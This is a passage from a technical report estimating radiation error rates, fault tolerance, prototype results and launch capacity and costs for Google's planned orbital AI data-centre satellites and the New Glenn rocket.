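They also found wrong data when the memory had reported no errors, so they concluded that most of the faults came from the processor's logic and its small on-chip memory. An error-correcting code in the main memory cannot catch these faults because it stores whatever result the processor sends, even a wrong one. The errors may also be more complex than single flipped bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports more than three million simulator hours of faults injected into the logic of a graphics processor, and single-bit flips made up a minority of the resulting errors.

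### Why answering queries can tolerate errors

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate one silent error per three million inferences, if each chip performs one inference per second, and call this "likely acceptable". The example satellite would probably have fewer silent errors per answer. At the 320,000 tokens per second estimated earlier for a 69 kW rack, it would produce about 18 billion tokens between silent errors, or 36 million answers if answers average 500 tokens.

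*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) notes that a single error can affect the rest of an answer, because a language model builds each token on the ones before it. Chips also process many requests together, so one error could affect several answers. Even if each error led to 100 bad answers, only about 1 answer in 360,000 would be bad, which is probably well below the rate at which a model makes mistakes without chip errors.

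The calculated result is worse if an error persists. In one of Memon and colleagues' runs, the accelerator labeled 61 images correctly and then labeled the next 39 "bird", although none of the ten test images showed a bird. It kept producing answers at the normal pace, and the system log, the power readings and a test of 0.5% of the memory showed nothing unusual. The errors ended only because the researchers had scheduled a reload of the chip. This chip was far simpler than a TPU and its main memory had no error-correcting code, so the experiment cannot be used to predict how often a TPU would fail in the same way.

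If each silent error on the example satellite lasted ten minutes and affected the whole rack, about 1% of its answers would come from a faulty machine. Most errors should be much shorter, because a TPU constantly overwrites its on-chip memory. Google has published how often silent errors occur but not how long they last, which may matter more for inference. A simple defense is to ask the model a test question with a known answer every minute or so and reset the chips if the answer is wrong. Memon and colleagues also recommend checking the content of the output, because a monitor that only confirms the computer is running would have missed their 39 wrong labels.

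### Why training is harder

Each training step starts from the model the previous step produced, so an error can persist after the faulty calculation ends. Altenbernd and colleagues measured this effect by corrupting matrix multiplications while training language models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on one Nvidia chip.

Many of the errors did no measurable damage to the model's performance. Computers store the model's numbers in a form of scientific notation, with a sign, digits and an exponent. Changing the sign or the digits had no noticeable effect, but changing the exponent can make a number enormously larger. Errors in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, mostly faded. They did far more harm in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model.

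Training software usually limits the size of each adjustment, which prevented most of the worst damage. But if an error made the total adjustment infinite, the limiter scaled everything to zero, wasting the step. In a job spread over many chips, one faulty chip could waste that step for all of them.

A fault rate that hardly matters in one rack could severely slow training on a large cluster. In the main experiment, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps on average. Suppose a step takes 10 seconds and every silent error sets training back by 40 steps. A single satellite would lose about seven minutes every 15.5 hours, or less than 1% of its progress. If Google's 81-satellite cluster trained one model together, a silent error would occur somewhere every 11 to 12 minutes, and the job would lose more than half its progress. This estimate is pessimistic because the researchers deliberately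 chose damaging errors, some of which lasted for several steps.

The rates on the ground are far lower. Altenbernd and colleagues cite reports that silent corruption disrupted Google's Gemini training every one to two weeks and a 54-day Meta training run six times. Meta's run used about 16,000 chips, and the example satellite would have silent errors more than 3,000 times as often per chip. However, Meta counted only the errors that its engineers noticed and traced, while Google's beam test was designed to find silent errors.

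### What checking would cost

The surest protection is to run every calculation more than once. Running it twice and comparing the results reveals nearly all temporary errors, but reduces the capacity of the satellite's 64 chips to that of 32. Running it three times reduces capacity by two-thirds, but lets the computer use the majority result and continue without a pause. That would be excessive for ordinary queries, but an operator could reserve it for a few important ones.

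Checksums require much less extra computation. Before multiplying two grids of numbers, the computer adds a row of column sums to the first and a column of row sums to the second. If the multiplication is correct, the extra row and column of the result will match the sums of its other entries. For blocks of 256 by 256 numbers, computing the larger result takes about 0.8% more arithmetic, plus the work of forming and comparing the sums. Rounding prevents the sums from matching exactly, so small errors can go undetected.

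A more serious weakness is that checksums do not extend easily to a model's nonlinear operations, as Altenbernd and colleagues note. They also describe an earlier attempt to use checksums on faulty machines from a real data center, which mostly failed, apparently because the faults lay outside the multiplication units.

Their own method tracks the size of each change to the model and repeats the step when that size jumps suddenly. This slowed training by about 1%, and the models performed as well as in error-free runs at all three model sizes tested. On the assumptions above, it would cut the 81-satellite cluster's loss from more than half to about 2.5%. For one satellite, the 1% slowdown would roughly cancel out the progress the method saved.

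The method has not been tested under orbital conditions. The researchers used a single chip and switched off their artificial faults while repeating a step. The method also looks only for harmful changes, so small errors can remain in the model. That is acceptable if an operator only needs a model that performs well, but not if two runs must match exactly.

### Saving progress after a crash

Crashes and uncorrectable memory errors call for a different remedy, because they stop the job. The usual answer is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, gives a formula for the time lost, which in simplified notation is

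share of time lost = s/T + R × (r + T/2)

where s is the time to save a checkpoint, T is the interval between checkpoints, R is the rate of failures and r is the time to restart. The last term is there because a failure destroys, on average, half an interval's work. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely puts more work at risk. The loss is smallest when T = √(2s/R).

The memory errors and crashes in the table add up to one stoppage every 38 hours for the example satellite and one every 28 minutes for the 81-satellite cluster.

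| Assumed speed | One satellite: save every | Time lost | 81 satellites: save every | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute to save, 5 to restart | 67 minutes | 3% | 7.5 minutes | about 45% |
| 5 seconds to save, 1 minute to restart | 19 minutes | 1% | 2.2 minutes | 11% |

The 45% is only a rough estimate, because the formula is accurate only for small losses. A large orbital cluster would need very fast checkpoints. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives 30 to 40 minutes for saving to remote storage on the ground, which would be far too slow here. Each satellite could instead copy its share of the training state into a neighbor's memory over the laser links.

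Checkpoints alone do not remove silent errors, because the computer may save the corrupted model. Li and colleagues therefore list checkpointing with redundancy and the ability to continue at reduced capacity among the tools that AI computing in orbit needs.

### Why the error rates in 2029 could differ

All these rates depend on the shielding. Turyshev estimates a dose of about 5 krad over five years for a sun-synchronous orbit at 600 km, behind 3.5 mm of aluminum. That is almost seven times Google's estimate behind 10 mm. In about two years, the memory would reach 2 krad, the dose at which Google saw irregularities, although the five-year total would still be well below 15 krad. If errors rose in proportion to dose, the example satellite would have a silent error every 2.3 hours. The increase would probably be smaller, because thin shielding lets in many electrons, which add to the dose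 but rarely flip bits. Even so, Google has good reason to accept the few hundred kilograms that thicker shielding would add.

The conversion from dose to errors is also approximate, because the same dose can come from quite different numbers of protons. In Memon and colleagues' beam, a 20 MeV proton delivered about 2.4 times the dose of a 58 MeV one. Protons that get through 10 mm of aluminum tend to be fast, so one rad in orbit may come from more protons than one rad in Google's test, and cause more errors.

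Google's published test did not include heavy ions, the nuclei of elements such as iron that make up about 1% of cosmic rays. A proton usually flips a bit indirectly, by striking a nucleus in the silicon and scattering fragments, whereas a heavy ion leaves a dense trail of charge directly. It can also trigger latch-up, a short circuit that may destroy a chip unless the power goes off quickly. More aluminum would not solve this. UC Davis' *Shields Up! Cosmic Rays a Challenge for Deep Space Travel* reports that the most energetic cosmic rays can pass through hundreds of metres of shielding. Heavy ions are rare, so they might add few bit flips to Google's totals, but a single latch-up could destroy a TPU.

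Berkeley Lab has tested for this by firing heavy ions at electronics since 1979, and has tested every generation of GPS satellites. But the ions in many test beams penetrate only a short way into solid material, so engineers may have to remove the heatsink and thin the chip. That is awkward for a processor that needs strong cooling and sits beside stacked memory.

Errors will also come in bursts, because the satellites will pass through the radiation belt over the South Atlantic on only some orbits, and a solar storm can raise the particle count for days. Operators know when the South Atlantic passes will occur, so they could save a checkpoint just before each one or schedule less sensitive work during it.

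The largest unknown is the chip. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that sensitivity to single particles has historically fallen as transistors shrank, but this trend does not hold beyond the 5-nanometre generation of chips. Ironwood also has about six times as much high-bandwidth memory per chip as Trillium. If uncorrectable errors rise in proportion, a rack of 64 Ironwood chips would have one every six or seven hours instead of every 40 hours. The error rate per bit may also be higher or lower in newer memory. On the ground, Nvidia's H100 had memory errors 3.2 times as often per chip as the older A100, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

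Public radiation data for the most advanced chips are scarce. Google described its 2025 results as the first published for a high-performance AI accelerator. In October 2026, Indiana University and the Belgian research center imec announced a program to test advanced electronic and optical components, according to Move the Needle. Google could repeat its own proton test on the 2029 chip fairly quickly, since the beam takes between less than a minute and about six hours to deliver a five-year dose.

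Google can use the prototype now in orbit to check the laboratory error rates directly. Rojas (2026), in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*, quotes Google as saying that the mission will gauge how the TPUs handle radiation, and Beals (2026), in *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, reported the first AI response from one of them on 30 October. If the prototype's four TPUs resemble Trillium and are behind 10 mm of aluminum, Google should see about 35 silent errors and 14 uncorrectable memory errors in a year of continuous work. Those counts would be enough to confirm the beam results to within about 20% for silent errors and 30% for memory errors.

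## Results from computers already flown in orbit

The prototype that could check those error rates has been in orbit since 1 October 2026. It can run only one of its four TPUs at a time, and only for about 20 minutes, which limits what Google can learn from it about heat and radiation. Figures below without a named source are new calculations from stated assumptions.

### The October 2026 prototype

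Beals announced in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (2026) that the satellite, which Google built with Planet, had launched on Transporter-18, a SpaceX flight shared by many customers. Rojas reported that the Falcon 9 rocket left from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. The rocket carried more than 100 other spacecraft, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌TPU在太空开机！Gemma 4开口第一句竟是首诗* (新智元, 2026).

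The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator. Planet based it on the platform that provides power, steering and radio for its Owl imaging satellites. Its enlarged solar panels generate up to 1 kW, according to *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026). Heat pipes carry heat from the chips to radiators. Google's engineers told reporters, possibly from 新智元, that the radiator is among the satellite's heaviest parts.

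Beals calls the chips "data center class" TPUs, which doesn't specify their generation. Trillium is a reasonable guess, since Google has already tested that chip in a proton beam. A tray of an Ironwood rack also holds four TPUs, so the prototype may carry something close to a standard circuit board.

Published accounts place the satellite in low Earth orbit without giving an altitude. SpaceX's Transporter flights usually go to sun-synchronous orbits that cross the equator in mid-morning, not near dawn. If the prototype's orbit crosses at about 10:30 at an altitude of about 550 km, it would spend roughly 35 minutes of every 96-minute orbit in Earth's shadow. It would need batteries during that time, so its test of Google's chips would not cover the near-continuous sunlight planned for 2029.

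Engineers spent about three weeks switching on and checking the satellite's systems. In the last week of October, they sent the first prompt as the satellite passed over a ground station, asking for a haiku in the voice of a TPU orbiting Earth. Gemma 4, an open Google language model loaded before launch, wrote one, and the satellite returned it while flying over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. The team then asked for limericks and a report on the satellite's systems. According to Stanciuc, Omar Sanseviero, who works on Gemma at Google DeepMind, said the model ran on stored solar energy, and a Google spokesperson told the technology site TechCrunch about four weeks after launch that the satellite was working normally.

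### Does heat or power set the limit?

Reports differ on why the chips run so briefly. NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), published on launch day, gives 15 minutes at a time and attributes the limit to heat. Stanciuc, following TechCrunch, gives about 20 minutes and attributes the limit to the 1 kW power supply. 新智元 also gives 20 minutes but attributes the limit to heat.

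Both explanations are physically plausible. If one TPU and its host computer together draw 1 kW, a 20-minute run would use 0.33 kWh, about a third of the 1 kWh the panels could collect in the sunlit part of a mid-morning orbit. That 1 kWh also has to cover the radios, steering, heaters and battery losses. This leaves enough energy for one run per orbit and perhaps two, but running all four TPUs together would drain the battery quickly.

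One long side of a refrigerator-sized satellite has an area of about 1.3 square metres and would radiate about 660 W of heat at 45°C. A 1 kW load would produce heat faster than that side could radiate it. The metal around the chips can absorb the excess for a while, since 20 minutes at 1 kW produces enough heat to warm 40 kg of aluminum by 33°C. After that, the chips have to stop until the metal cools.

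Power probably limits how many TPUs run at once, and heat probably limits how long each run lasts. The difference matters for the 2029 launch because a larger solar array would not help a satellite that cannot get rid of its heat. Google could show whether this is right by publishing the chip temperature, radiator temperature and battery charge during one run.

### What the first month showed

The haiku is evidence that the whole chain works, from the ground station through the host computer to the TPU and back. It is almost no evidence about endurance, because a chip writes a poem of that length in about a second, too little time to heat the radiator or receive much radiation.

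It also shows that at least one of the four TPUs survived the launch, which according to Rojas involves intense vibration and loads of up to ten times the force of gravity. Even if all four survived, the sample is so small that the failure rate could still be as high as 53% per chip, at the usual 95% confidence level. Google would learn more about whether a rack of 64 will arrive intact by shaking dozens of boards on a test stand.

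*Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space* (Beals, 2026) presented hardware survival and cooling as the main subjects of the work. According to Stanciuc, Google was about to begin its heat and radiation tests in orbit at the start of November. The table separates what the mission has demonstrated from the measurements a designer would want.

| Subject | Demonstrated by 1 November 2026 | Measurement needed for a 2029 design |
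|---|---|---|
| Surviving launch | At least one working TPU | Condition of all four TPUs |
| Running a model | Gemma 4 answers prompts | Speed and power under a full load |
| Cooling | Planned runs of 15 to 20 minutes | Temperatures from chip to radiator |
| Radiation | No interruption reported | Silent errors, memory errors and crashes per hour of work |
| Lifetime | About four weeks in orbit | Gradual loss of performance over years |

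### How many errors can the prototype catch?

The estimate of 35 silent errors and 14 uncorrectable memory errors a year assumed that all four TPUs would run continuously. One TPU running for 20 minutes per orbit does about a twentieth as much work, which lowers the expected yearly totals to about two silent errors and less than one uncorrectable memory error.

Such small numbers could not confirm the laboratory rates. If the true average is two silent errors a year, there is a 14% chance of seeing none, so a year without errors could be due to chance rather than a lower error rate. Google would also have to check every result against a known answer to notice a silent error.

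Google would catch more errors if it timed the runs for the satellite's passes over the South Atlantic, where most of the protons in low orbits arrive. The satellite makes several of these passes a day, each usually lasting less than 20 minutes. If one TPU ran through every pass, Google might detect up to nine silent errors and three memory errors in the year. A count of nine would still have a statistical uncertainty of about a third, but Google could use it to detect an error rate several times higher than the beam test predicted. Google most needs to know about a rate that high before it orders chips for a whole rack.

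The mission can provide even less evidence about gradual damage. A year in orbit should deliver less than a tenth of the dose at which the memory in the beam test first showed irregularities, so the laboratory result already predicts that a chip will last the year. An early failure would be more informative than survival, though it might come from a broken joint or a power fault instead of radiation.

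### From two prototypes to three

Planet described the two satellites originally due by early 2027 as "flying in tandem with high bandwidth cross link communications". Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) reported that Google wanted to validate the laser links for machine-learning jobs split between satellites. In SpaceNews' *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google*, Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, said formation flying and the shedding of heat from the TPUs also needed testing.

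Google has instead launched one satellite, slightly ahead of that date, and now plans to launch two more in 2027. The October flight therefore covers the chips and cooling in the original plan, and the pair will cover the links and formation flying. This also fits Kitson's count of three launches, the second of which is more likely to be the 2027 pair than a lone second prototype.

Splitting the work lets Google correct faults in the computer before it builds the pair, and Stanciuc reports that the 2027 launch depends on how well the chips hold up. But the link results may arrive later than under the first plan. Planet's original contract covered two demonstration satellites, so either the contract now covers more or another manufacturer could build part of the next batch.

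According to SpaceNews, Marshall said Planet took the work because it fit with Owl and offered "an option on a big program in the future", which Marshall thought could need thousands of satellites. It is unknown whether that option covers the 2029 satellites. An Owl platform with larger panels supplies 1 kW, so a satellite with a hundred times that power would need a largely new design, whoever builds it.

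### What the 2027 link test must show

If the 2027 pair of satellites used existing commercial laser terminals, Google would learn about formation flying but very little about its own network. It would learn more by testing whether data-center fiber-optic transceivers can link two moving satellites, ideally at the 800 Gbps each way that Google reached in a bench test.

According to 新智元, Google compares the aiming problem to keeping a beam on a coin from kilometres away while both ends move. The design paper sets a stricter limit of 5 mm on a 5 km link, which is half the radius of a 2 cm coin. Aiming will probably be hardest when the satellites enter or leave Earth's shadow, because the sudden temperature change bends panels and telescope mounts. A test should therefore run through many complete orbits, with the TPUs working and any pumps on.

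How often a link drops matters as much as its speed. A link that dropped once an hour would interrupt joint work far more often than radiation, which by the earlier estimate would stop a job on the example satellite every 38 hours. But software can usually recover more easily from a brief loss of signal than from a crash. Google needs to know how long each dropout lasts, and whether two TPUs on different satellites can finish a training job together despite the dropouts.

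Power limits how much of the full link the pair can carry. The planned link has 24 transceivers at each end. At an assumed 20 W each, they would use 480 W per end, nearly half of what the October prototype generates. Stanciuc reports that the 2027 satellites will produce more power. Even so, Google could reasonably fly two or three transceivers per satellite, enough to test whether several wavelengths can share a telescope.

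The schedule is the weak point. Google has given only the year, 2027, for the pair's launch. If the pair flew in January, engineers would have about two years to use the results. If it flew in December, they would have 12 to 15 months before the New Glenn launch, minus about three weeks for initial checks, and the 2029 satellites should already be under construction by then. Engineers could still correct a poor pointing controller with new software at that stage, but replacing a telescope with the wrong mount would be much harder.

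Google can protect itself by giving the 2029 satellites a laser terminal that can be attached late in assembly, or by designing each satellite to be useful on its own. The second option requires little compromise, since a single rack can hold a very large language model.

### Starcloud's H100 and earlier computers

Starcloud ran a language model on a data-center chip in orbit before Google did. Its satellite, launched in November 2025, carried an Nvidia H100, which OODA Loop's *‘Greetings, earthlings’* describes as 100 times more powerful than any graphics processor previously in space. The model was a version of Google's Gemma, which reached orbit on a competitor's chip almost a year before it ran there on a TPU. Google can still claim the first answer from a data-center TPU in orbit.

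Starcloud went further by also training a model. In December 2025 its satellite trained nanoGPT, a small language model made for teaching, on the works of Shakespeare. This training usually takes only minutes on one data-center chip. If an H100 were as sensitive to radiation as Google's TPU, it would have one silent error about every 41 days of continuous work at the dose Google expects, so a run of minutes would almost certainly finish without one. The demonstration shows that training software can run in orbit, but not whether long training can succeed despite the faults that make it difficult.

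新智元 gives no running time, power or fault count for these runs. An H100 draws up to 350 or 700 W, depending on the version, which puts Starcloud's satellite in the same class as Google's prototype, with one powerful chip running and far below the scale of a rack.

The best evidence about sustained operation comes from much weaker computers. Li and colleagues at two Beijing universities report on BUPT-1, a satellite with ordinary commercial processors. Its telemetry showed that heat and available energy, which both change along the orbit, determined how much of its nominal computing capacity the operators could use. That agrees with the short runs on Google's prototype. A satellite's chip count overstates its useful output unless its solar array and radiator can power and cool every chip at once.

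In another case described by Li and colleagues, heat interrupted a model that answers questions about images. Such a model builds up working memory as it processes a request, and a shutdown erases that memory unless the system saves it first. Li and colleagues therefore treat recovering this memory as part of running the service. Any job longer than 20 minutes has the same problem on Google's prototype. The 2029 satellites would face it mainly during eclipses, which operators can predict, and after crashes, which happen without warning.

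The same researchers tested software updates on a second satellite, BUPT-2. Their system, SateLight, sends only the parts of an application that have changed, rebuilds the new version on board and can return to the old one if something goes wrong. It cut transmission time by an average of 57% and by up to 91%, and every update arrived correctly. This is encouraging for maintaining satellites that nobody can visit, but the saving may not carry over to new AI models, because retraining tends to change nearly all of a model's weights.

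The European satellite Φsat-1 used AI on a small, specialized chip to discard cloudy images before sending the rest to Earth. Hewlett Packard Enterprise tested general-purpose servers on the International Space Station, using the station's power and cooling. Neither of these older projects had to run a data-center chip under sustained load with only a small satellite's power and cooling.

### The step to a rack-scale satellite

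The table compares the prototype with the example satellite of 64 TPUs and 100 kW. The last row assumes that the prototype makes one 20-minute run per orbit and that the example satellite idles through its eclipses.

| Quantity | Prototype | Example satellite | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical power | up to 1 kW | 100 kW | 100 times |
| TPUs on board | 4 | 64 | 16 times |
| TPUs running at once | 1 | 64 | 64 times |
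| Power per TPU on board | 250 W | 1,560 W | 6 times |
| TPU-hours of work per year | about 1,800 | about 540,000 | 300 times |

The step looks smallest when measured by the number of chips. It is nearly twenty times larger when measured by hours of work, which determine how many radiation errors the hardware will have and how much it will wear. At the error rates from the beam tests, two silent errors a year would become more than 500.

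A rack-scale satellite needs a different kind of cooling system from the prototype's, as well as a larger one. The prototype could radiate its full 1 kW from two sides of its body. A compact box around a 100 kW rack has about 10 square metres of surface, so it would have to radiate 10 kW per square metre, about 19 times what a surface at 45°C emits. The larger satellite therefore needs radiators that unfold, with joints or flexible pipes to carry heat across the hinges. It also cannot rely on its metal to absorb the heat for 20 minutes, because 100 kW would warm a tonne of aluminum by almost 7°C every minute. Google could prepare for this by running one prototype TPU at reduced power for several orbits, until the temperatures settle into a repeating pattern.

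High power also makes wiring difficult. At 28 volts, a common level on small satellites, 1 kW takes a current of 36 amperes, while 100 kW would take about 3,600 and need very heavy cables. Designers would raise the voltage, as they did for the space station, whose arrays work at about 160 volts. But at such voltages the thin, electrically charged gas in low orbit can cause arcs between solar cells, so the array needs more careful insulation.

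The prototype also cannot test communication among the chips inside a satellite, because it runs only one chip at a time. Google can test most of this on the ground, in a vacuum chamber large enough for the computer, even if the open array and radiators don't fit.

If the two 2027 satellites had 10 kW each, the increase from 1 kW to 100 kW could be made in two tenfold steps. Each satellite could also keep several TPUs running together for whole orbits. However, each would need about 37 square metres of solar panel, which may be more than a modified Owl can carry.

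## Launch records and price forecasts

Google's satellites will launch on a rocket that had flown only three times when the companies announced the contract. Its only launchpad was still under repair at the time. The rocket's capacity limits how many satellites Google can send in 2029. Its price matters more for the long-term plan, which depends on launches becoming far cheaper. The payload, volume and cost estimates below are new calculations unless a source is named.

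### What New Glenn can carry to this orbit

Blue Origin states that New Glenn can carry 45 tonnes to low Earth orbit. That figure applies to an orbit tilted 51.6° to the equator, and a sun-synchronous orbit at 650 km is harder to reach. The rocket's fairing, the shell that protects the cargo during the climb, is seven metres across.

Part of the difference comes from Earth's rotation. A rocket at Cape Canaveral already moves east at about 409 metres per second, and it keeps much of that speed on the way to a 51.6° orbit. A sun-synchronous satellite travels slightly westward, so the rocket has to cancel the eastward motion. The change requires about 360 metres per second of additional velocity, and climbing from 200 km to 650 km requires about 250 more.

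A rocket flying straight from Cape Canaveral to a 98° orbit would pass over Palm Beach and Miami, so it has to head out to sea and then turn south. This turn, called a dogleg, wastes some of the rocket's speed, which adds to the cost of the launch. The estimate below includes 300 metres per second for this loss.

The rocket equation converts these speeds into tonnes:

velocity gained = exhaust velocity × ln(mass at ignition / mass at burnout)

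New Glenn's upper stage has an exhaust velocity of about 4.36 km per second. In the table, the stage is assumed to hold 175 tonnes of propellant, weigh 20 tonnes empty, and supply all the extra speed.

| Destination | Extra velocity | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Low orbit at 51.6° | none | 45 tonnes (Blue Origin's figure) |
| 650 km sun-synchronous, from California | 610 m/s | about 34 tonnes |
| 650 km sun-synchronous, from Florida | 910 m/s | about 29 tonnes |

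Rockets launched from California can fly south over open ocean. Blue Origin and the US Space Force announced plans in April 2026 for a New Glenn pad at Vandenberg, but the pad does not exist yet. 钛媒体's *谷歌选择蓝色起源“新格伦”火箭执行太空AI计算项目发射任务* summarizes the Google contract without giving the launch site or the version of the rocket.

New Glenn's 45-tonne capacity is also unproven. The heaviest satellite it has carried weighed about 6 tonnes, and the first 48 internet satellites it is due to launch for Amazon weigh about 27 tonnes in total. If the early rockets could lift only 27 tonnes to a low orbit, the same method would give 16 to 20 tonnes for Google's orbit.

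### Mass or folded volume?

The example satellite weighs an estimated 3 to 5 tonnes. If a tenth of the payload goes to the frame that holds and releases the satellites, a launch from Florida could carry five to eight of them. A launch from California could carry six to ten, and an underperforming early rocket two to five.

Whether the satellites would fit in the fairing depends mainly on the solar array. If the usable space is a cylinder 6 metres across and 12 metres tall, and the folded satellites fill half of it, they occupy about 170 cubic metres. Rigid solar panels might each be 5 cm deep when folded, including hinges and gaps, and a flexible blanket about 1 cm.

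| Part of the example satellite | With rigid panels | With a flexible blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Solar array, 371 m² | 18.6 m³ | 3.7 m³ |
| Radiator, 93 m² | 4.7 m³ | 4.7 m³ |
| Computer and spacecraft body | 5 m³ | 5 m³ |
| Total | 28 m³ | 13 m³ |
| Satellites in 170 m³ | 6 | 12 |

With rigid panels, the rocket would run out of space at about the same point as it reached its mass limit, so Google would gain little from a lighter satellite unless its array also folded more tightly. If the array used flexible blankets instead, mass would set the limit.

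Google may not want to fill the rocket, because five satellites would be enough to test formation flying and each extra one adds to the loss if the launch fails. One launch would also carry far fewer racks than a data center needs. At five to eight racks per flight, the 144 racks of an Ironwood superpod would take 18 to 29 New Glenn launches.

Blue Origin is developing a larger version, the 9x4, named for its nine first-stage and four upper-stage engines; the current 7x2 has seven and two. The company advertises a payload of more than 70 tonnes to low orbit for the 9x4 and a fairing 8.7 metres wide. Scaling the Florida estimate in proportion to advertised payload gives about 45 tonnes to Google's orbit, enough for eight to thirteen example satellites.

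The 7x2 is still the more likely choice for early 2029. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon Buys 120 Blue Origin Rocket Launches* that the 9x4 has not flown and that Amazon will be its first customer. Amazon's new flights start in 2029, so Google could use a 9x4 in the first quarter only if Amazon flew one earlier that quarter or the order of customers changed.

### Three flights and an explosion

New Glenn reached orbit on its first flight but lost its reusable first stage during the descent (Dunn, *Jeff Bezos’ Blue Origin finally launches massive New Glenn rocket*, 2025). The second flight went entirely to plan. On the third, a fault in the upper stage left the customer's satellite too low to be useful (Fortune, *Blue Origin launches New Glenn, suffers issue deploying craft*, 2026).

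| Date | Payload | Outcome | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Test hardware for Blue Ring, Blue Origin's space tug | Reached orbit | Lost |
| 13 November 2025 | Two NASA probes bound for Mars | Success | Landed |
| 19 April 2026 | BlueBird 7, a satellite for mobile phone service | Wrong orbit, satellite lost | Landed after its second flight |

Three flights, two of them successful, are too few to estimate reliability precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate ranges from 9% to 99%. A common rule for small samples, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives an estimate of 60%. None of the flights went to a sun-synchronous orbit.

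US regulators cleared New Glenn to fly again on 22 May 2026. Six days later a rocket exploded on the pad during a hot-fire test, in which engineers run the engines while clamps hold the rocket down. The explosion injured nobody but destroyed the rocket and severely damaged the pad, according to Scientific American.

Blue Origin's *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026) traces the accident to the main oxygen valve on one of the booster's BE-4 engines. By early August, engineers had extensively tested the valve and whole engines. They chose a small modification that they could fit to existing engines. They expected the new parts by the end of that month, which left the autumn for testing engines with the modified valve before the next flight.

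The propellant tanks, which take a long time to replace, survived, as did a booster and three upper stages in a nearby building. Blue Origin kept building 7x2 stages and stored them. Under a new procedure, crews join the stages horizontally, lift the rocket upright at the pad with a crane, and then add the payload. Blue Origin expects this method to allow more frequent launches, but no New Glenn prepared this way has flown yet.

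Blue Origin had promised to fly New Glenn again before the end of 2026. *蓝色起源新格伦火箭因发射台重建延误复飞推迟至2027年1月* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that chief executive Dave Limp moved the flight to January 2027 in a November memo, blaming delays in rebuilding the pad that were partly due to summer storms. *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027* (Galluccio, 2026) gives 22 January as the earliest date. Eight months would be a fast recovery for a pad that suffered such a large explosion.

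### What has to happen before early 2029

The January flight has to show that the new engine valve works and that the upper stage, which failed in April, has been fixed. The upper stage matters particularly to Google because it would have to deliver several heavy satellites to a precise orbit. Blue Origin also needs either a finished launch pad in California or permission to fly dogleg trajectories from Florida and practice flying them.

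New Glenn then has to fly much more often. Public schedules list about 14 flights in 2027 and 2028 before Google's, including lunar landers for NASA, Amazon satellites and a US intelligence mission. The rocket has never flown more than twice in twelve months. If all 14 flights succeeded, the rule that gives a 60% chance of success today would give about 89%, and two failures among them would lower it to 79%. Google's satellites will all be on one rocket, so a single failed launch could lose all of them.

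Other customers are also booking launches with Blue Origin. On 25 November, the company announced two dedicated launches for EnduroSat, a satellite manufacturer. On 3 December, Amazon (2026) announced an order for 120 New Glenn launches, starting in 2029, to carry more than 5,000 internet satellites. If those launches were spread over five years, Amazon's order alone would require an average of 24 flights a year. Blue Origin would also need rockets for its own planned data-center satellites.

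Amazon's order could help Google by giving Blue Origin money and a reason to expand. Blue Origin said in October that it was investing in its Florida site to support several flights a week by the end of the decade. But Amazon, with 120 launches, has far more bargaining power than Google, with one. Google's satellites may fly before Amazon's new campaign speeds up if they are on time, but if they are six months late, they may have to compete with it for a launch slot.

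Google would also have few alternatives. Aviation Week's *Amazon Commits To 120 Additional New Glenn Launches* describes an industry struggling with rocket supply. 凤凰网 reports that SpaceX is phasing out launches of its main rocket, Falcon 9, and prioritizing tests of its successor, Starship.

A launch in the first quarter of 2029 is possible, since Blue Origin would have about 26 months between the January flight and the end of that quarter. A delay seems more likely than not. Blue Origin planned New Glenn's first flight for 2020, but the rocket didn't fly until 2025. The satellites are also a new design, which could cause a delay too.

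### The forecast of $200 per kilogram

Launch prices hardly matter for one research flight, but they decide whether a large fleet makes sense. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues forecast that the price of reaching low orbit could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035. They base this on a learning curve, the pattern in which a product's price falls by a steady percentage each time the total amount produced doubles:

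price = starting price × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

Google estimates from SpaceX's history that the price per kilogram falls by about 20% (the learning rate) each time the total mass launched doubles. The estimate starts from the introduction of the Falcon Heavy rocket, when SpaceX charged about $1,800 per kilogram and had launched about 400 tonnes in total. Reducing the price from $1,800 to $200 takes 9.85 doublings, which multiplies the total mass launched by about 920, to roughly 370,000 tonnes. At 200 tonnes per flight, that is about 1,800 Starship launches, or 180 a year for ten years.

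The researchers note that the answer depends heavily on the starting point and that different choices of data give learning rates from 18% to 24%. Repeating their calculation with these rates shows how much the answer varies.

| Learning rate and starting price | Mass needed for $200/kg | Starship flights | Flights a year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24%, from $1,800 | 103,000 tonnes | 510 | 51 |
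| 20%, from $1,800 | 368,000 tonnes | 1,840 | 184 |
| 18%, from $1,800 | 861,000 tonnes | 4,300 | 430 |
| 20%, from $3,600 | 3.2 million tonnes | 15,900 | 1,590 |

The last row uses the price the paper gives for Falcon 9, the rocket that has launched most of SpaceX's satellites. A small change in the learning rate changes the number of flights eightfold, so the 2035 date is much less certain than the formula implies.

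The flatness of the curve also helps Google, because the paper's forecast price for the mid-2030s rises only to $300 if 72% less mass is launched. If Starship launches less than expected over the decade, cheap launches would therefore be delayed but still possible.

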